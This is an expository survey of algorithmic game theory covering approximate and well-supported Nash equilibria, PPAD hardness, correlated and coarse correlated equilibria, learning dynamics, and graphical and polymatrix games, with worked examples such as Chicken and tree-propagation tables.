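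In *Discovering Expert-Level Nash Equilibrium Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Li and Deng (2025) tested LegoNE on the known polynomial-time algorithms for two and three players. LegoNE reproduced every published guarantee to five decimal places, in at most 80 seconds each. They then had a language model write programs and gave it LegoNE's results as feedback. Using only operations known before 2007, the model found a two-player algorithm with the 1/3 guarantee in two rounds. The model may have read about the human-designed algorithm during training, although its own had a different structure. In 11 rounds, the model also found a three-player algorithm that guarantees 0.5. Recall cannot explain this result, because the best previous algorithm guaranteed 0.6.

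In October 2026, Li and Li brought the two-player guarantee below 1/3, to about 0.30954. They began after Davit Gondauri sent them a preprint that reported improving on 1/3 by 7.5 × 10⁻⁴⁵, and looked for a new construction that would give a larger improvement. OpenAI's Codex, an AI coding agent, proposed and refined the candidate algorithms and developed the proof, using operations from the researchers' earlier work.

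The new algorithm begins with the Tsaknakis–Spirakis descent. It then fixes the row player's new strategy and solves a linear program for the column strategy that minimises the larger of the two players' regrets. The dual solution gives the row player another strategy, and the algorithm repeats the step with that one. It then does the same with the players' roles exchanged, which gives four candidate profiles in all. In the fifth candidate, each player mixes their strategy from the point where the descent stopped with their first new strategy, and the algorithm chooses both mixing probabilities to minimise the larger regret. It returns the best of the five candidates.

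For the proof, Li and Li suppose that all five candidates have regret above some number r. The properties of the linear programs then imply inequalities about the game's payoffs. Combining these inequalities leaves only five unknowns, and exact computer calculations show that no values of the unknowns satisfy the inequalities if r is above 0.30954. The algorithm uses no randomness, although Tsaknakis and Spirakis had thought it might be needed.

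Symmetric games, in which the players have the same actions and exchanging their roles changes nothing, allow a slightly better guarantee. *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (Jaillet and Farina, 2026) reaches 1 − 1/√2, about 0.2929, by solving only zero-sum games. Let v be the value of the first zero-sum game. If both players of the original game use one player's optimal strategy from this zero-sum game, their regret is at most v. The other player's optimal strategy yields a second strategy with regret at most 1 − 2v. The better of these two strategies again has regret at most 1/3.

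To improve on this, the algorithm repeatedly mixes in a strategy that reduces the payoff from the most profitable deviations. Doing this once lowers the guarantee to about 0.323, and doing it thirteen times lowers it to 0.3.

Even the best of these guarantees is weak for predicting behaviour. If payoffs range from $0 to $100, a player at a 0.31-approximate equilibrium might still gain $31 by switching strategies. But these are worst-case figures, and the regret in a particular game may be much smaller.

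### When every action in use must be nearly best

A player with small regret may still sometimes play a bad action. In the output of the three-step algorithm above, row 1 has a payoff of 0.5 and row 3 has a payoff of 0. The row player's regret is only 0.25 because regret averages over both rows.

An ε-well-supported equilibrium rules this out by requiring every action in each player's support to have an expected payoff within ε of a best response's. The output above is therefore only 1/2-well-supported. The gadgets in the PPAD-completeness proof rely on this stricter condition, and the profiles from the sampling argument satisfy it.

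The best polynomial-time guarantee for well-supported equilibria is 1/2. According to Jaillet and Farina, the guarantee fell from 2/3 in 2010 to about 0.653 in 2019, and Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis reached 1/2 in 2023. The 0.30954 algorithm doesn't improve on this, because a profile with small regret can still put some probability on bad actions.

### Why very small errors probably take longer

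Polynomial-time algorithms for finding an ε-approximate equilibrium might exist for every fixed ε. An ordinary PPAD-completeness proof is unlikely to rule this out, because if the problem were PPAD-complete for some fixed ε, the sampling method would solve every problem in PPAD in quasi-polynomial time.

Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, therefore used a stronger assumption, PPAD-ETH, about END-OF-LINE, the basic path-following problem of PPAD. Under PPAD-ETH, solving END-OF-LINE takes time 2^Ω̃(n), where n is the length of the description of its two circuits and Ω̃(n) means at least n, apart from constant factors and fixed powers of log n. If PPAD-ETH is true, then for some constant ε > 0, finding an ε-approximate equilibrium of a two-player game with N actions each takes time N^((log N)^(1−o(1))), where o(1) shrinks to zero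 as N grows. This lower bound almost matches the running time of the sampling method.

Rubinstein's reduction turns circuits of length n into a game with roughly N = 2^√n actions. Since log₂ N is √n, N^(log₂ N) is 2ⁿ. At n = 100, leaving out smaller factors, the game would have 1,024 actions and an N^(log₂ N)-time algorithm would take 2¹⁰⁰ steps. A much faster algorithm would solve END-OF-LINE faster than PPAD-ETH allows.

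Each action can hold only about √n bits of information, but the fixed-point problem depends on all n. Rubinstein solves this problem with ideas from probabilistically checkable proofs (PCPs), which a verifier can check by reading a few randomly chosen places. The construction first encodes each string on the path with an error-correcting code, so that strings that differ in even one bit have encodings that differ in a fixed fraction of places. A point that is approximately right in most coordinates can then identify an end of a path.

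A PCP verifier can normally reject an invalid proof, but a PPAD problem always has a solution, so there is nothing to reject. When a point is far from any valid encoding, Rubinstein's function instead moves it in the same default direction as all other such points, so it cannot be a false solution.

Rubinstein's evidence for PPAD-ETH is the exponential lower bound for black-box algorithms described earlier. The theorem also leaves open how small ε has to be. A polynomial-time algorithm for ε = 0.1 would not contradict any proven result or common assumption.

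### A PCP theorem for PPAD

Before Rubinstein's proof, Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein had shown that the same lower bound would follow more simply from PPAD-ETH and the "PCP for PPAD" conjecture. The conjecture implies that equilibria are hard to find even if a small fixed fraction of the players may have large regret. This holds even for polymatrix games in which each player has two actions and at most three neighbours. In a polymatrix game, each player's payoff is the sum of their payoffs from separate two-player games, one with each neighbour.

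OpenAI proved the conjecture in September 2026, in a paper that the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists as *A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD*. Quasilinear means that the reduction multiplies the problem's length n by at most a power of log n. A reduction that squared n would be much less useful, because an exponential lower bound in n would become exponential only in the square root of the new length.

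The theorem removes one of two assumptions behind a result on errors that shrink as the game grows. In *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, Golowich (2026) assumed both PCP for PPAD and PPAD-ETH, and proved that no algorithm can improve the sampling method's exponent, log N/ε², by any fixed power when the error shrinks more slowly than 1/√N. Earlier techniques could only justify a lower bound of about log N/ε on the exponent. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, the earlier bound is 100 log N and the sampling method's exponent is 10,000 log N.

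The earlier proofs start from a game with m small players on each side, where each small player is affected by only a few others. Two large players each choose a block of t small players and an action for everyone in it. Payoffs come only from pairs of small players that affect each other, and two blocks contain about t²/m such pairs on average. With m = 10,000 and t = 10, the average is 0.01, so all payoffs are tiny and ε must be tiny too.

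Golowich gives one of the large players much longer blocks, of about m/t small players each, so that two blocks share a few pairs. Listing every combination of actions for a long block would make the game far too big, so Golowich keeps only about 2ᵗ combinations, chosen so that mixing them can still represent every strategy on a reduced scale. Payoffs then shrink by a factor of about t/√m, which is 0.1 in the example, instead of 0.01. Golowich obtained these results with OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

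### More players

The guarantees get worse as the number of players grows. A method by Sébastien Hémon, Michel de Rougemont and Miklos Santha extends an algorithm with error α to one more player, raising the error to 1/(2 − α). Starting from the three-player guarantee of 0.5, this gives 2/3 for four players and 3/4 for five. With more players, the error approaches 1, which any profile achieves.

Deng and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable under PPAD-ETH. For every fixed ε below 1, even 0.99, there is a number C such that finding an ε-approximate equilibrium in C-player games takes quasi-polynomial time in the length of the payoff table. C depends on ε but not on the number of actions.

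The reduction starts from a game in which finding a δ-approximate equilibrium is hard for some small δ. In the new game, each of the C players submits a list of t action combinations from the original game, one for each round of a filter. In each round, the filter scores combinations by how well their actions would do against the current mix of submissions. It then removes weight from low-scoring lists until a fraction q of the round's starting weight remains. A player gets 1 if their list never loses any weight, and 0 otherwise. The average payoff is therefore at most qᵗ. With q = 0.9, for example, 44 rounds bring this bound below 0.01.

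Suppose that no round's mix of submissions gives a δ-approximate equilibrium of the original game. Then each round has enough low-scoring combinations for the filter to take all the required weight from them. A player who switched to a list of the highest-scoring combinations would almost certainly get 1. Since the average payoff is near zero, the players' regrets would average close to 1, so the profile could not be an ε-approximate equilibrium. Therefore, in any ε-approximate equilibrium of the new game, at least one round's mix of submissions gives a δ-approximate equilibrium of the original game.

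### The best approximate equilibrium, after the 2026 refutations

The sampling method can also find an approximate equilibrium whose total payoff is close to the best possible, because its candidates include an approximation to every exact equilibrium. Braverman and colleagues proved a nearly matching lower bound for this problem, assuming the ordinary exponential time hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes time 2^Ω(n).

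The reduction turns a formula into a game with about 2^√n actions. If the formula has a solution, the game has an equilibrium in which the players' average payoff is 1. Otherwise, every approximate equilibrium has an average payoff below some constant less than 1. An algorithm that found an approximate equilibrium with close to the best average payoff would therefore determine whether the formula has a solution.

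The OpenAI and Anthropic algorithms that refuted ETH in October 2026 solve 3-SAT with n variables in time 2^O(n log log n/√log n). The improvement appears very slowly as n grows, and ignoring constants, the exponent falls to n/2 only when n reaches 2²⁵⁶. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that algorithms of this type have no proved advantage on general 3-SAT formulas with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

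The lower bound for the best approximate equilibrium no longer follows from ETH, but a slightly weaker version follows from the older Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt introduced in 1990. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to this hypothesis, under which satisfiability for formulas of length L cannot be solved in time 2^(L^(1−c)) for any constant c > 0. The new algorithms do not contradict it, because their exponent stays above n^(1−c) for every such c once n is large.

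Brunner and colleagues prove that lower bounds based on ETH generally carry over with a small loss in the exponent, even when the reduction takes longer than polynomial time. For the equilibrium problem, suppose an algorithm ran in time N^((log N)^0.9) on games with N = 2^√n actions. This equals 2^(n^0.95), which ETH rules out for 3-SAT. A polynomial-time algorithm would be even more surprising, since it would solve 3-SAT in roughly 2^√n time.

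PPAD-ETH is also consistent with the new algorithms, although they speed up END-OF-LINE. The condition that a string is an end of a path can be written as a logical formula about as long as the two circuits, so a faster algorithm for satisfiability also finds such a string faster. But the new algorithms reduce the exponent by less than a factor of log n, and Deng and colleagues point out that PPAD-ETH already allows for factors of this size. A stricter version of the assumption, with 2^Ω(n) in place of 2^Ω̃(n), would now be false. An algorithm that solved 3-SAT in time 2^(n^0.99) would refute both PPAD-ETH and the Satisfiability Hypothesis.

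## Are correlated and other kinds of equilibrium easier to find?

Allowing a small error does not seem to make Nash equilibria easy to find. Another way to relax the problem is to drop the requirement that players randomise independently. In a game given by a payoff table, this makes even the best exact equilibrium easy to find.

### Following a recommendation

Robert Aumann introduced the correlated equilibrium in 1974. A mediator draws an action for each player from a joint probability distribution that all players know, and privately recommends to each player their own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying a recommendation while the others obey theirs. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the recommendations are independent.

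*Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other.

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Straight | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In two of the Nash equilibria, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. In the third, each driver swerves with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 14/3, about 4.67.

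Suppose a mediator picks each of the three outcomes without a crash with probability 1/3. A driver who hears "straight" knows that the other heard "swerve", so the driver gets 7 by obeying and would get 6 by swerving. A driver who hears "swerve" knows that the other is equally likely to have heard either word. The expected payoff is then (6 + 2)/2 = 4 from obeying and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 from going straight. Both drivers therefore obey, and each has an expected payoff of (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5. No mixture of the game's three Nash equilibria gives both drivers at least 5, because their payoffs add up to at most 28/3 in each equilibrium.

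### A linear program

Write x(a) for the probability that the mediator draws the combination a. Player i has no reason to replace a recommended action b with another action c if

Σ [uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(c, a₋ᵢ)] · x(b, a₋ᵢ) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all combinations a₋ᵢ of the others' actions. A correlated equilibrium satisfies this inequality for every player and every pair of actions, and its probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1.

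The payoffs are known numbers, and no unknown multiplies another, so this is a linear program. A Nash equilibrium would also require every x(a) to be a product of separate probabilities, so unknowns would again be multiplied together. With two players and 20 actions each, the program has 400 unknowns and 760 inequalities of this kind, and a computer can solve it easily.

We can also maximise any linear objective, such as the total payoff, over the correlated equilibria. In Chicken, let p be the probability that both swerve, and q and r the probabilities of the two outcomes in which only one does. The inequalities for drivers who hear "swerve" reduce to p ≤ 2q and p ≤ 2r. Adding them gives p ≤ q + r, and since the probabilities sum to at most 1, p is at most 1/2. The best correlated equilibrium has p = 1/2 and q = r = 1/4, and gives each driver an expected payoff of 5.25. Finding the best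 Nash equilibrium is NP-hard even with two players, as Gilboa and Zemel proved in the paper that established this contrast.

A coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker condition than a correlated equilibrium. Players decide whether to obey before they hear their recommendation, and their only alternative is to commit to a single action. The definition therefore needs one inequality for each player and action, instead of one for each player and pair of that player's actions. The two concepts coincide when every player has two actions, but they can differ sharply when players have three.

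Suppose two players each choose A, B or C. Both get 3 if they agree on A or on B, and 1 if they both choose C. A player who chooses A or B against C gets 2, and all other payoffs are 0. If the mediator recommends A to both, B to both or C to both with equal probability, obeying gives an average payoff of 7/3. The best fixed choice, A or B, gives only 5/3, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to choose C would gain 1 by switching to A. In fact, tossing a coin between A and B is better than C whatever the other player does.

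### Learning without a mediator

Players who meet repeatedly can reach these equilibria by learning, with the history of play taking the mediator's role. A player's regret is how much more they would have earned per round, on average, by playing the best fixed action in every past round. If every player's regret is at most ε, picking a past round at random and recommending its actions gives an ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, because the equilibrium is defined by the same condition.

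Smooth fictitious play keeps this regret low. Each player calculates the average payoff that each action would have earned so far, and plays each action with probability proportional to e raised to η times that average. The number η grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, so players increasingly favour the actions with higher averages. Roughgarden shows that the history becomes an ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium after a number of rounds proportional to log m/ε², where m is the largest number of actions any player has. With 1,000 actions and ε = 0.1, log m/ε² is about 700. Each player needs to know only their own payoffs and what the others have played.

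Reaching a correlated equilibrium takes a finer kind of regret, which measures, for each pair of actions b and c, how much a player would have gained by playing c instead every time they played b. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proposed that players switch from b to c with probability proportional to this regret. Rules of this type need a polynomial rather than logarithmic number of rounds.

These rules do not generally lead to a Nash equilibrium, because the history can contain coordination that does not show in each player's separate frequencies. If two drivers in Chicken take turns swerving, their history is a correlated equilibrium in which each swerves half the time. If each tossed a coin instead, swerving would have an expected payoff of 4 and going straight 3.5, so they would not be in equilibrium. In two-player zero-sum games, the separate frequencies do approach a Nash equilibrium.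 Roughgarden points out that smooth fictitious play cannot approach one that quickly in every game, since that would contradict Babichenko and Rubinstein's lower bound on communication.

### Games too large for a table

The linear program has one unknown for each combination of actions. For the 20 shopkeepers from the first section, with two prices each, that means over a million unknowns.

Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2008), in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*, found a way around this for games that meet two conditions. The numbers of players and actions must be polynomial in the length of the game's description, and there must be a fast way to compute a player's expected payoff when everyone randomises independently. The shopkeepers' game meets the second condition because each shopkeeper's expected profit is a sum over only eight cases. Many other compactly described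 games also meet it, including polymatrix games and congestion games, in which players choose resources, such as roads, and the payoff from each resource depends on how many players use it.

Their method works on the dual of the linear program, which has one unknown for each player and ordered pair of different actions. For the shopkeepers, the dual has only 40 unknowns, but it has an inequality for every combination of actions. We can read each unknown as a player's tendency to switch from one action to another. A solution would be a set of tendencies for which the players' expected gains from switching add up to at least 1 at every combination, counting each player's switches as if the others stayed put.

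No such tendencies exist. For any tendencies, each player has a mixed strategy that the switching leaves unchanged, because as much probability enters each action as leaves it. If everyone plays such a strategy, switching gains nothing on average, so it cannot produce a gain at every combination of actions. The dual therefore has no solution, and a correlated equilibrium must exist. This argument builds on one by Hart and David Schmeidler and needs no fixed-point theorem.

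To turn the proof into an algorithm, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden run the ellipsoid method on the dual. This method keeps track of an ellipsoid, or stretched ball, where a solution could still be. At each step it finds an inequality that the centre violates, discards the half of the ellipsoid that the inequality rules out, and encloses the rest in a smaller ellipsoid. They obtain each violated inequality by computing the mixed strategies that switching leaves unchanged.

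The search is called "ellipsoid against hope" because it is bound to fail. But by the time the region is too small to contain a solution, the algorithm has collected a polynomial number of mixed-strategy profiles that together rule out every set of tendencies. A small linear program then finds weights that mix these profiles into a correlated equilibrium.

The original Papadimitriou-Roughgarden algorithm handled rounding incorrectly. Stein, Parrilo and Ozdaglar (2010), in *Exchangeable equilibria contradict exactness of the Papadimitriou-Roughgarden algorithm*, found a three-player game with two actions per player on which the algorithm can miss every exact correlated equilibrium. The inequalities the algorithm collects are averages of the dual's inequalities, and these averages can need more digits than the analysis allowed for.

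*Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games* (Jiang and Leyton-Brown, 2010) solved this by replacing each mixed-strategy profile with a single combination of actions. The method fixes one player's action at a time, choosing each so that the expected gain from switching stays at or below zero. Each inequality it collects is then one of the dual's own constraints, so the extra digits never arise. The result is an exact equilibrium with fractional probabilities that uses few combinations, at most 41 out of more than a million for the shopkeepers.

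The condition on the number of actions is essential. In *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) study polytope games, in which each player chooses a point in a flat-sided shape that may have exponentially many corners. They prove that finding even an approximate correlated equilibrium in these games is PPAD-complete, and therefore as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. Learning does not avoid this difficulty, because in d dimensions any learning rule needs a number of rounds exponential in d to reduce the finer kind of regret to 1 divided by a polynomial in d. This bound on learning does not depend on any unproved assumption.

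### The best equilibrium of a compact game

The ellipsoid method finds a correlated equilibrium, but we can't choose which one. If we want one with the highest total payoff, the inequalities of the dual change, and finding a violated inequality becomes harder. Even when all switching tendencies are zero, it requires deciding whether any combination of actions has a total payoff above a given threshold, which is NP-hard for many compact games.

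Papadimitriou and Roughgarden prove that finding the best correlated equilibrium is NP-hard for polymatrix, congestion and graphical games. The problem can be solved in polynomial time for symmetric games and for graphical games whose graph of who affects whom is close to a tree. Barman and Ligett show in *Finding any nontrivial coarse correlated equilibrium is hard* that, for compact games in general, it is NP-hard even to find a coarse correlated equilibrium whose total payoff is strictly better than the worst possible.

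### When several players deviate together

All these equilibria guarantee only that no player can gain by deviating alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players get 0.6 each if they both cooperate and 0.2 each if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so the only correlated equilibrium is for both to defect. But each would gain 0.4 if they switched to cooperation together, so no outcome is safe from both individual and joint deviations.

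Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, therefore look for a distribution that minimizes the incentive to deviate. They calculate the average gain to a group's members for every group of players that is allowed to deviate and every joint action it could switch to. A minimum average-strong equilibrium (MASE) makes the largest of these averages as small as possible, so it always exists.

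In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the MASE picks one player at random to cooperate and has the other defect. Each player expects 0.5. A player who always defected would expect 0.6, and each player would also get 0.6 if both always cooperated, so the largest average gain is 0.1. The total payoff is 1, compared with 0.4 when both defect. But the MASE is a compromise, not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to cooperate would gain 0.2 by defecting. It is therefore hard to see why selfish players would obey in a game they play once.

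With a full payoff table, a linear program finds a MASE in polynomial time. In compact games, finding one is NP-hard, even if players can only deviate alone and a small error is acceptable. A coarse correlated equilibrium only requires the largest gain from deviating to be at most zero, whereas a MASE requires it to be as low as possible, which may be well below zero.

Liu and colleagues' algorithm for compact games treats the problem as a zero-sum game. One player chooses combinations of actions to make deviating unattractive, and the other chooses a group and its deviation. Both use a learning rule that adds random noise to past results and picks the single best choice, so neither has to store an exponentially long list of probabilities. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds.

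The algorithm finds the best choice quickly by using a graph that links two players if they both affect the same player's payoff. It breaks the graph into small overlapping sets of players and combines their solutions. With at most A actions per player, each round takes time proportional to A^(w+1), where w is the graph's treewidth, which is small when the graph is close to a tree. The time also grows with the number of groups that may deviate, so allowing every possible group to deviate is practical only with few players.

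Liu and colleagues prove that, if the strong exponential time hypothesis holds, no algorithm can replace A in this bound with a smaller number. Their proof encodes the problem of colouring a graph so that linked points have different colours. But the usual form of the strong hypothesis implies the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), so the algorithms of October 2026, which refute ETH, refute the strong hypothesis too. The lower bound now depends on a weaker form, under which satisfiability takes about 2ⁿ time when clauses can be of any length. The new algorithms do not directly settle whether this weaker form holds.

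Averaging also assumes that a group's members can share their gains. If they can't, a group will deviate only if every member gains, so the natural measure is the smallest gain in the group. Liu and colleagues show that minimising this measure is NP-hard to approximate, even when the number of action combinations is polynomial in the number of players and the treewidth is two.

### What a correlated equilibrium gives up

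The most obvious drawback of correlated equilibrium is that it needs a mediator. With a public signal such as a traffic light, players can only coordinate on Nash equilibria, because everyone sees the whole recommendation. To get 5 each in Chicken, the drivers need private recommendations, because if each knew the other had also been told to swerve, each would go straight.

Aumann argues that correlated equilibrium does not require a mediator. Suppose players start with the same beliefs about the world, including how everyone will act, and then receive different information. If each player always chooses the best action given what they know, their play follows a correlated equilibrium. Players don't need to randomize, because the probabilities describe other players' uncertainty about their actions. On this view, Nash equilibrium needs special justification because it makes sense only if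 players somehow know each other's strategies. However, shared starting beliefs are a strong assumption, and the argument does not hold as stated without them.

Correlated equilibria also give less precise predictions. They include every Nash equilibrium and every mixture of Nash equilibria, so a forecaster must allow for more outcomes. Coarse correlated equilibria are even less precise, and they can include actions that are never sensible, as the game with A, B and C shows.

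This matters less for someone who only wants to know how bad the total payoff can get. The usual measure is the price of anarchy, which is the best possible total divided by the total at the worst equilibrium. Roughgarden proved that many known bounds, including ones for traffic routing and auctions, apply unchanged to coarse correlated equilibria, because their proofs share a standard form that doesn't assume that players choose independently. A city planner can therefore rely on such a bound even if drivers only learn from experience and never reach a Nash equilibrium.

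## Does it help if each player is affected by only a few others?

In many large games, each player's payoff depends directly on only a few others. A shopkeeper competes with the shops nearby, and an employee deals mainly with a manager and a few colleagues. Such games have short descriptions, and the ellipsoid method finds a correlated equilibrium in them quickly. Finding a Nash equilibrium can still be hard. The difficulty depends on the pattern of connections and on how much regret we accept.

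### Short descriptions

Kearns, Littman and Singh introduced graphical games in *Graphical Models for Game Theory* (2001). In a graphical game, each player is a point in a graph, and their payoff depends only on their own action and the actions of their neighbours, the players connected to them by a line. Distant players still matter indirectly, because neighbours react to their own neighbours.

If each of n players has m actions and d neighbours, describing the graphical game takes n·m^(d+1) numbers, while the full payoff table takes n·mⁿ. For twenty players with two actions and three neighbours each, that is 20 · 2⁴ = 320 numbers instead of about 21 million. Every game is a graphical game if we link all the players to each other, but then the description is as long as the table.

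In a polymatrix game, each linked pair plays a separate two-player game. A player chooses one action, uses it in all of these games, and receives the sum of the payoffs. If each player has m actions, each neighbour therefore adds only m² numbers to the description of a player's payoffs. With two actions and ten neighbours, a player needs 40 numbers in a polymatrix game and 2¹¹ = 2,048 in a general graphical game. Some graphical games cannot be written this way, such as one where a player earns a bonus only when two neighbours both cooperate, because the payoff does not split into one contribution from each neighbour.

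### Close to a tree, or close to a path

Treewidth measures how close a graph is to a tree, which is a connected graph without loops. To calculate it, we put the players into overlapping groups and arrange the groups in a tree. Every linked pair must share at least one group, and the groups that contain any given player must form a connected part of the tree. The width of the arrangement is the size of its largest group minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width we can achieve. Pathwidth is defined the same way, except that the groups must form a single line.

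For a chain of players A–B–C, the groups {A, B} and {B, C} give a width of 1. If 20 shopkeepers stand in a ring, the groups {1, 2, 3}, {1, 3, 4} and so on up to {1, 19, 20} form a line of width 2, the smallest possible. Every tree with at least two players has treewidth 1, but the pathwidth of a tree that keeps branching grows slowly with the number of players. If all n players are linked to each other, both widths are n − 1. The same measures matter for equilibria without randomisation, which *Pure Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games of Bounded Width Revisited* (2026) studies.

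### Two passes over a tree

Kearns and colleagues designed an algorithm for graphical games on trees. It restricts each player to a grid of probabilities, such as the multiples of 1/100. We choose any player as the root. Every other player then has exactly one neighbour closer to the root, called their parent, and any other neighbours are called their children.

The first pass goes from the ends of the tree to the root. For each player V with parent W, the algorithm fills in a table with one entry for each pair of strategies w and v. The entry is "yes" if V and everyone beyond V can be in equilibrium when W plays w and V plays v. To decide this, the algorithm looks for strategies for V's children that meet two conditions:

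- each child's own table has a "yes" for that child's strategy together with v;
- v is a best response to w and the children's strategies.

Any combination of the children's strategies that meets both conditions is a witness, and the algorithm stores the witnesses for each "yes". A player at the end of the tree has no children, so their strategy only has to be a best response to w.

The root has no parent, so its table is a list of strategies that have witnesses. The second pass starts by picking one of these strategies and one of its witnesses, which fixes the strategies of the root's children. For each child, it then picks a witness for the child's strategy and its parent's, and continues down the tree until every player has a strategy. The method works because the players beyond V affect the rest of the tree only through V's strategy, v.

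Suppose the players in the chain A–B–C each show heads or tails. A wants to match B, B wants to differ from C, and C wants to match B. Each player gets 1 for succeeding and 0 otherwise. Their probabilities of heads are a, b and c, each limited to 0, 1/2 or 1. With C as the root, the first table lists A's best responses to B.

| | a = 0 | a = 1/2 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | yes | no | no |
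| b = 1/2 | yes | yes | yes |
| b = 1 | no | no | yes |

The second table is for B and C, with the witnesses in brackets.

| | b = 0 | b = 1/2 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | no | no | yes (a = 1) |
| c = 1/2 | yes (a = 0) | yes (a = 0, 1/2 or 1) | yes (a = 1) |
| c = 1 | yes (a = 0) | no | no |

C, the root, wants to match B. If c is 0, the table allows only b = 1, and C would switch to heads. If c is 1, it allows only b = 0, and C would switch to tails. If c is 1/2, C would also switch unless b is 1/2. So B and C must both play 1/2. All three values of a are witnesses for that pair, so the game has exactly three equilibria on this grid, all listed in the tables. Without the grid, B and C must still play 1/2 because they are playing matching pennies, but A can choose any probability.

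The tables can also help find a good equilibrium. If the algorithm stores the highest payoff achievable alongside each "yes", it can approximately maximise the total payoff, the payoff of one chosen player, or the payoff of the worst-off player.

### How fine the grid must be

The equilibria of the chain happen to lie on a very coarse grid. In general, the grid may not contain any exact equilibrium, so the algorithm accepts every strategy whose regret is at most ε. The grid must be fine enough that moving from an exact equilibrium to the nearest grid point leaves every player with regret at most ε.

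Kearns and colleagues prove that a step of ε/(2^(k+2) · k · log₂ k) is small enough, where k is the number of players in the largest neighbourhood, including the player in the middle. If each player has three neighbours and ε = 0.1, the step is 1/5,120. *On Sparse Discretization for Graphical Games* (Ortiz, 2014) shows that a much coarser grid is enough, with a step of ε/(2md) for m actions and at most d neighbours. In the same example, with two actions per player, that step is 1/120.

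The difference matters because the algorithm may have to check every combination of strategies for a player and their neighbours. With three neighbours, there are about 7 × 10¹⁴ combinations on the original grid and about 214 million on the coarser one. The work grows linearly with the number of players but much faster with the number of neighbours, k. Ortiz estimates that it grows like 2^(k²) on the original grid and like kᵏ on the coarser one, while the description of the game grows like 2ᵏ.

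If the numbers of actions and neighbours are bounded, the running time is polynomial in both the number of players and 1/ε, so the algorithm is a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme. Luis Ortiz and Mohammad Irfan, in *FPTAS for Mixed-Strategy Nash Equilibria in Tree Graphical Games and Their Generalizations* (2016), give such a scheme that also covers polymatrix games on trees, as long as the number of actions is bounded. A player in a polymatrix game can have hundreds of neighbours and still have a short description, so trying every combination of the neighbours' strategies would take far too long. Because the player's payoff is the sum of the payoffs from each neighbour, the algorithm can instead go through the neighbours one at a time and keep only a rounded running total.

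### Graphs with loops

An algorithm can handle loops by merging players until the graph becomes a tree. In a ring of four players A–B–C–D, merging B and D gives the chain A–(B, D)–C. The tables for the merged pair have an entry for every combination of their strategies, and the algorithm must check that B and D each play a best response, since they still have separate interests. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of players merged into one.

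Treewidth limits how many players have to be merged. Ortiz shows that an ε-approximate equilibrium can be computed in time polynomial in the number of players and 1/ε if the treewidth and each player's number of actions and neighbours are bounded. If the treewidth grows like the logarithm of the number of players, the time is still polynomial for any fixed ε.

NashProp (Ortiz and Kearns, 2003) leaves the loops in place. There is no root, so every player sends a table to every neighbour and keeps updating it as tables arrive from its other neighbours. All entries start as "yes" and can only change to "no", so the updates eventually stop. They never remove an equilibrium on the grid, but they can leave entries that belong to no equilibrium.

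This can happen with only three players. Suppose each chooses heads or tails, and A wants to differ from B, B from C, and C from A. The only equilibrium is for all three to toss fair coins. But the tables also keep the entries in which two neighbours choose opposite sides with certainty, because every such entry has support from the next player in the ring. Three players in a ring cannot alternate between two sides, but this conflict appears only when the whole ring is checked. NashProp therefore has to search through the remaining entries, and there is no general guarantee that the search will be quick.

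### Exact equilibria

An approximate equilibrium is not always good enough. Elkind and colleagues point out that a few players may care about even small gains, which makes it hard to choose an ε that suits a large population. Approximate equilibria may also have much higher total payoffs than any exact one, so they can be a misleading benchmark for what selfish players can achieve.

Kearns and colleagues also describe an exact version of their algorithm for players with two actions. It uses no grid, so each table covers a continuous square of strategy pairs. The "yes" regions always form a finite number of rectangles, some of which are only lines or points, because a player who randomises must be indifferent between the two actions, and an indifferent player is content with any probability. In the chain, the "yes" region of A's table is three line segments: a = 0 when b is below 1/2, every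 value of a when b is 1/2, and a = 1 when b is above 1/2. Combining the children's tables can multiply the number of rectangles, and the only general bound on that number is 3ⁿ for n players, or about 3.5 billion for 20 players.

In a follow-up paper, *An Efficient, Exact Algorithm for Solving Tree-Structured Graphical Games*, the same three researchers announced a polynomial-time method for finding one exact equilibrium. Five years later, *Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games on Trees Revisited* (Elkind, Goldberg and Goldberg, 2006) showed that the method's output is not always an equilibrium. The natural correction takes exponential time on some trees.

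The corrected algorithm is fast if the players form a path, because each player then has only one child and the number of places where the rectangles begin or end grows by at most two from one player to the next. Elkind and colleagues use this to find an exact equilibrium in quadratic time, and extend the method to rings. For paths, they also find an exact equilibrium whose total payoff is within any chosen amount of the best. They prove that on branching trees, every two-pass algorithm of this type needs exponential time in the worst case, even if the pathwidth is only 2 and each player has a bounded number of neighbours.

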